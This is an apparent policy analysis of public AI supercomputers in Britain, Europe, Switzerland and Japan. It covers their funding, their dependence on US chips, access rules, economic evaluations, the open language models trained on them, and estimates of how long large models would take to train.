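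The EU wants the gigafactories to be working by mid-2028, according to Andrei Stan's *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (2026). That date looks very optimistic. LUMI-AI, which has its funding in place, will take at least two and a half years from the choice of host to the first users. The gigafactories have less than two years from the opening of bids, and most of their funding has yet to arrive.

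Gigafactories will work differently from AI Factories. EuroHPC owns LUMI-AI and can reserve it for small companies to use for free. A gigafactory's investors will want their money back, so its operators will need paying customers.

### How much independence the money buys

All four schemes aim for some form of "sovereignty", which to governments partly means control over who uses a machine and for what. Public ownership provides this control. DSIT will set the access policy for its new machine whichever institution runs it, and Swiss universities could set aside a fifth of Alps for open models without asking a cloud company. A government can also get priority by contract, as AIRR intends to do with its rented computing, but the supplier can raise its price when the contract ends.

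Sovereignty can also mean not depending on another country for technology, and the schemes are much weaker by that measure. Alina Maria Stan notes that the chips in the EU's gigafactories will still be American. Cambridge is planning a "Sovereign AI Innovation Lab" with the American companies AMD and Dell, according to IET's *UK sovereign AI lab to be hosted at the University of Cambridge*. The table shows who supplies the main machines.

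| Scheme | Machine | Builder | Main AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Isambard-AI | HPE (US) | NVIDIA (US) |
| UK | Dawn | Dell (US) | Intel (US) |
| UK | Zenith | Dell (US) | AMD (US) |
| Switzerland | Alps | HPE (US) | NVIDIA (US) |
| Japan | ABCI 3.0 | HPE (US) | NVIDIA (US) |
| EU | JUPITER | Eviden, now Bull (France), and ParTec (Germany) | NVIDIA (US) |
| EU | LUMI-AI | Bull (France) | AMD (US) |

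Dependence on US chips has already caused trouble. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. The UK, Japan, Finland and 15 other allies were exempt, but Switzerland was not, and neither were Poland, Czechia and Estonia, which are helping to pay for LUMI-AI. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

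Defenders of the schemes reply that independence is a matter of degree. The American rule would not have forced Alps to shut down, because owners can keep using chips they already have. But that protection lasts only as long as the hardware. DSIT warned in its 2025 roadmap that most of Britain's public research machines would reach the end of their lives within 18 months, and a government has to go back to the suppliers each time it replaces one.

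Buying chips from several companies also protects Britain against one company's prices or shortages, though not against a decision by the US government. DSIT made using several suppliers one of its principles for AIRR, which now has chips from NVIDIA, Intel and AMD.

Europe has gone furthest in building its own machines. Marchandon reports in *Europe expands AI computing network with €390 million order from France's Bull* that the French state bought Bull from its indebted parent, Atos, for up to €404 million. The LUMI-AI order, Bull's largest ever, is worth nearly as much as the state paid for the company. Finland's Nokia supplies the networking, but IBM supplies the storage and AMD all the processors, according to Scientific Computing World's *Europe expands AI supercomputing network with €388 million Bull contract*. Europe can therefore still assemble a supercomputer, but it imports the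 most important parts.

Britain is also trying to enter the market as a chip supplier. In DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), ministers aim for strength in a few areas that other countries need and accept that they "will not seek to replicate every part of global supply chains". The contracts with Fractile, OLIX and Lumai are the first large test of this idea. They are worth about a fifth of the new machine's budget and cover only inference, so researchers who want to train a model on it will probably still use American GPUs.

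## Who uses the machines, what they have produced, and how they compare with private clusters

### How users get time

Isambard-AI is free for researchers, public bodies and small and medium-sized companies whose applications succeed. A UKRI committee ranks the applications by quality and checks them against government priorities, according to Olson's *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (2026). About three quarters of the time goes to academic research and the rest to companies, mostly small ones. At the 2025 opening, the machine's director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, said private businesses could also bid for paid time if DSIT approved, according to ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* (2025).

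Awards vary widely in size. Small companies can get up to 20,000 GPU-hours to develop products that are not yet on the market, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. That is less than four hours of Isambard-AI's full capacity. Start-ups backed by Sovereign AI, the government's £500 million venture fund, can get up to a million GPU-hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million GPU-hours a year, so a dozen start-ups with full awards would use up a quarter of it, the same share that all companies combined get now.

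Free computing time is a substantial subsidy. The government's £225 million works out at about £1 per GPU-hour over Isambard-AI's five-year contract if users keep the machine 90% busy. At that rate, the largest Sovereign AI award is worth about £1 million. When Olson asked why Bristol doesn't charge when demand is so high, McIntosh-Smith said that charging would displace some socially valuable projects.

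AIST charges for ABCI and runs it much like a commercial cloud. Now that Japan's commercial clouds have grown, AIST wants ABCI 3.0 to concentrate on start-ups and on difficult research that serves national needs. It has relaxed its limits on the size and length of jobs so that users can train larger models.

CSCS allocates time on Alps through calls for proposals, apart from the share set aside for the Swiss AI Initiative.

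### Safety research on the British machines

Safety was part of the case for AIRR from the start. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* said in 2023 that the machines would support "critical work into frontier risk mitigation". In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government promised dedicated computing time to the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities.

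Other safety researchers have used Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025) lists AI safety among the subjects that early users studied on phase 1. The university also describes a later project on how to train AI agents to be secure and how easily they can be corrupted. Neither description gives the GPU-hours used for safety work or any results from it.

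The government also asked its evaluators whether AIRR had led to "safer AI", according to the contract notice in BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*. Salmon, who summarised the finished evaluation in November 2026, reports findings on innovation, skills and partnerships but none on safety.

### What the British studies found

The consultancy London Economics carried out that evaluation for £265,224. It covers the construction of Isambard-AI and Dawn and their first period of operation, and relies partly on a survey of users. Researchers at 43 British universities ran 414 projects. About two fifths of all users said access had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority said the benefits outweighed the time and resources they had spent getting access.

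The project counts are solid evidence that many researchers want the machines. The survey answers about benefits are weaker evidence, because people who receive free computing have a reason to praise it and "innovation" can mean anything from new code to a product with customers. A survey of users also leaves out rejected applicants, who could show what happens to similar projects without the machines. The same weakness affects a May 2026 survey, cited by Olson, in which 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they could not otherwise have done their work.

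London Economics found that capacity was sufficient during the period it studied but that demand was beginning to strain it, particularly because of Sovereign AI. In roughly the first five months of 2025, almost 60 projects used about 100,000 GPU-hours on phase 1, around a sixth of what its 168 GPUs could have supplied. By December 2026 the full machine, 32 times as large, was running at more than 90% of capacity, and some applicants were requesting ten times the available time.

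#### The estimate of £6 for every £1

A companion report's central estimate is that Britain's public investment in AI computing returns £6 for every £1. The report probably came from a contract that DSIT (2025) gave London Economics for "a framework for quantifying the benefits" of such investment. The contract ended in March 2026, only eight months after the full Isambard-AI system opened. That is too short for research to produce much economic output, so most of the benefits must be forecasts.

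An earlier study by the same firm illustrates the assumptions behind such an estimate. London Economics (2026) put the benefits of ARCHER2, the national machine for general science, at £4.2 billion over its intended five-year life, or £8.30 for every £1 of public money, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Supercomputer delivers £8 for every £1 spent*. Academic research and development accounted for £3.7 billion of this, so the result depends mainly on how much academic research is worth to the wider economy, which is very hard to measure.

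The costs in the ARCHER2 study were £100 million for the computer and £400 million for the research done on it, so the £8.30 is a return on both together and doesn't show what an extra £1 of hardware would earn. If the AI estimate follows the same approach, the £6 is reasonable support for funding AI research in general but a poor guide to how large the next machine should be.

#### An implausible estimate of demand

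Salmon reports that the consultancy Technopolis estimated Britain's current demand for AI computing at 33–40 billion hours a year on an H100, the type of GPU inside each GH200. Meeting that demand would take 3.8 to 4.6 million GPUs running all year without a break, or about 700 to 840 machines the size of Isambard-AI.

That is very hard to believe as a measure of what British users consume, because Britain would have to be using about as much computing power as all the large American data centres tracked by the research group Epoch AI combined. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an anonymous website that uses Epoch's data, puts the hardware in those centres at 4.1 million H100-equivalents.

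The study estimates that national facilities meet about 15% of demand, which would be 5 to 6 billion GPU-hours, over 100 times Isambard-AI's maximum. Dawn and Zenith are far too small to supply the difference. If Isambard-AI and Dawn's actual capacity is 15% of the total, British use is around 0.3 billion GPU-hours, roughly a hundredth of the headline figure. The 15% may be a share of users rather than hours, or the headline figure may include computing that people would like but don't have.

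The underlying survey, Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, asked people about their current use and expected needs. Technopolis acknowledges that the way it sent out invitations probably over-represented users of national facilities. A few large users could also distort the total when researchers scale up their answers to a whole country.

Technopolis expects demand to reach 1.1 trillion H100-hours by 2031, about 30 times today's level. In 2025 the UK government expected growth of only 5.7 times by 2035. At the H100's rated 700 watts, the Technopolis forecast would require about 88 gigawatts for the GPUs alone, nearly twice Britain's peak electricity demand. Newer chips will use less power for the same work, but the savings won't be large enough to make the forecast a sensible basis for planning. DSIT (2025) gave an older estimate that is at least on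 a scale a government could build. In the evidence for its roadmap, which it later corrected, it put public-sector demand in 2030 at 0.2 gigawatts, 20 times the capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn combined.

### Language models from the three machines

The best-known product of Alps is Apertus, a language model that ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released in September 2025. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training text covered more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and about 40% of it was in languages other than English.

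Most companies that let people download their models keep the training data secret. The Apertus team published the model, the training code and the means to reconstruct the data, so that outsiders can check what the model was trained on. This openness made the data harder to assemble, because the team used only publicly available text and left out pages whose owners had told AI companies not to collect them. It also removed text that others had collected before the owners objected.

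Language models can also memorise passages and repeat them word for word, which can cause privacy and copyright problems. To reduce this, the team left out a fraction of the tokens when scoring the model's predictions during training. The model never learns to predict those tokens from that passage, so its output tends to diverge from the original wording.

Training the larger version of Apertus took 4,096 of Alps's GPUs. The developers reported results close to those of the best fully open models on multilingual tests. There are few such models because few developers publish their data, and Apertus never rivaled the strongest commercial models. More than a year later, it is mainly useful to people who need to inspect a model or adapt it to a neglected language.

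BritLLM, a University College London project that uses Isambard-AI, has similar aims. It produces open models, training data and tests for British needs, and its languages include Welsh. Pontus Stenetorp, who works on the project, says the team has already produced state-of-the-art multilingual models with the machine's help, although the University of Bristol gives no scores to support this. The team also wants to know how far language models generalise from their training data and how far they memorise it, which researchers can study much better when they control the data.

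In Japan, AIST and the Institute of Science Tokyo used the previous ABCI to build Swallow. They took Llama 2, which the American company Meta had trained mostly on English, and trained it on about 100 billion more tokens, mainly Japanese. This takes much less computing than training a new model, but the result still depends on Meta's choices about the original data. The Japanese company Preferred Networks also used ABCI for its PLaMo models.

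### How long a large model would take

A standard rule gives the number of operations needed to train a model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which brings the total to six. For the larger Apertus:

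6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs have a combined 16-bit peak of 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Training usually achieves well under the peak because GPUs wait for data and for each other. At 40% of peak, a good but realistic rate, the run would take 2.9 million seconds, or 34 days. It would use about 4.4 million GPU-hours, between a fifth and a quarter of the Swiss AI Initiative's yearly share of Alps. Failures, restarts and preliminary experiments would add to the total.

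The table applies the same method to other models. The last column assumes 220,000 GPUs because Olson reports that the American company Anthropic has access to more than that many NVIDIA chips at a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee. The calculation treats them all as H100s, though newer chips would be faster. The totals for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates, since the developers have not published figures.

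| Model | Operations | All of Isambard-AI | 220,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow 70B (added training only) | 4.2 × 10²² | 5 hours | 8 minutes |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 16 days | 9 hours |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 34 days | 20 hours |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 113 days | 3 days |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 years | 66 days |

These times help to test two claims that McIntosh-Smith made to ITPro in July 2025. One was that Isambard-AI could train a model with a trillion parameters in a matter of weeks. This is true for a model like Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. If a model used all trillion parameters for every token, Isambard-AI could train it on fewer than a trillion tokens in a month, far too few to train it well.

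The other claim was that Britain could now train "the latest versions" of ChatGPT from scratch. Isambard-AI could have trained the original GPT-4 in about four months if it had done nothing else. But a training run on the scale of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that same month, would take longer than the machine's five-year contract. Grok 4 is well over a year old, so it probably understates the scale of the largest models of late 2026.

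### Public and private shares

Epoch AI found in 2025 that companies' share of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers had risen from about 40% in 2019 to about 80%. The dataset covered only a minority of such machines worldwide, so the exact split is uncertain, but the trend is too large to be a result of incomplete coverage.

Using a different measure, Epoch more recently estimated that five large American cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to the Russian publisher Открытые системы (2026). The total private share must be higher, because this figure omits every other company. But universities and governments use some of this privately owned computing power by renting it, as AIRR plans to do.

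The American data centres in Epoch's data have the equivalent of 4.1 million H100s, or about 16,400 "AI exaflops" in the units of Britain's AIRR target. The 420 AI exaflops that ministers want by 2030 would be less than 3% of what those data centres already have.

### Whether the public machines are too small to matter

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* argues that only a few countries will be able to match the computing scale of the leading companies. The training times above support this. Isambard-AI could not have produced a leading model even when it opened, and a machine ten times its size would still need most of a year for one training run like Grok 4's. A government that bought public machines to compete with those companies would be wasting its money.

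In Olson's article, McIntosh-Smith answers that "you can still build something that's good enough". Cosine, a start-up using Isambard-AI, is training a language model for banks, phone companies and arms manufacturers. They could run it on their own servers and fall back on it if an American supplier cut them off. The case for spending public money on this is weakened because a bank can already download a capable Chinese model for free. Olson points out that British firms get a say in what Cosine's model learns, but firms that value this could presumably pay for it.

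The case for public supercomputers is stronger for research that nobody expects to sell. At Oxford, researchers are using Isambard-AI to train AI that could help create personalised cancer vaccines. A team at Imperial College London is building a model from National Health Service data that might detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood test. The Rosalind Franklin Institute is studying how the structure of the placenta affects pregnancy. Companies might eventually pay for some of the medical work, but they have little reason to fund the placenta research or a language model for Cornish.

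Such projects don't need a cluster the size of Anthropic's. By the formula above, even a 20,000-hour award is enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on nearly 700 billion tokens. A larger machine would mostly shorten queues and make room for more projects.

How time is divided matters more, especially now that the machine is nearly full. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns that public computing schemes can end up simply subsidising incumbents, and suggests that governments explore conditions on access. One condition could be that companies given very large free awards of time publish their models, as the Apertus team did. Start-ups would probably object that this gives their product away, but they could pay for their time instead.
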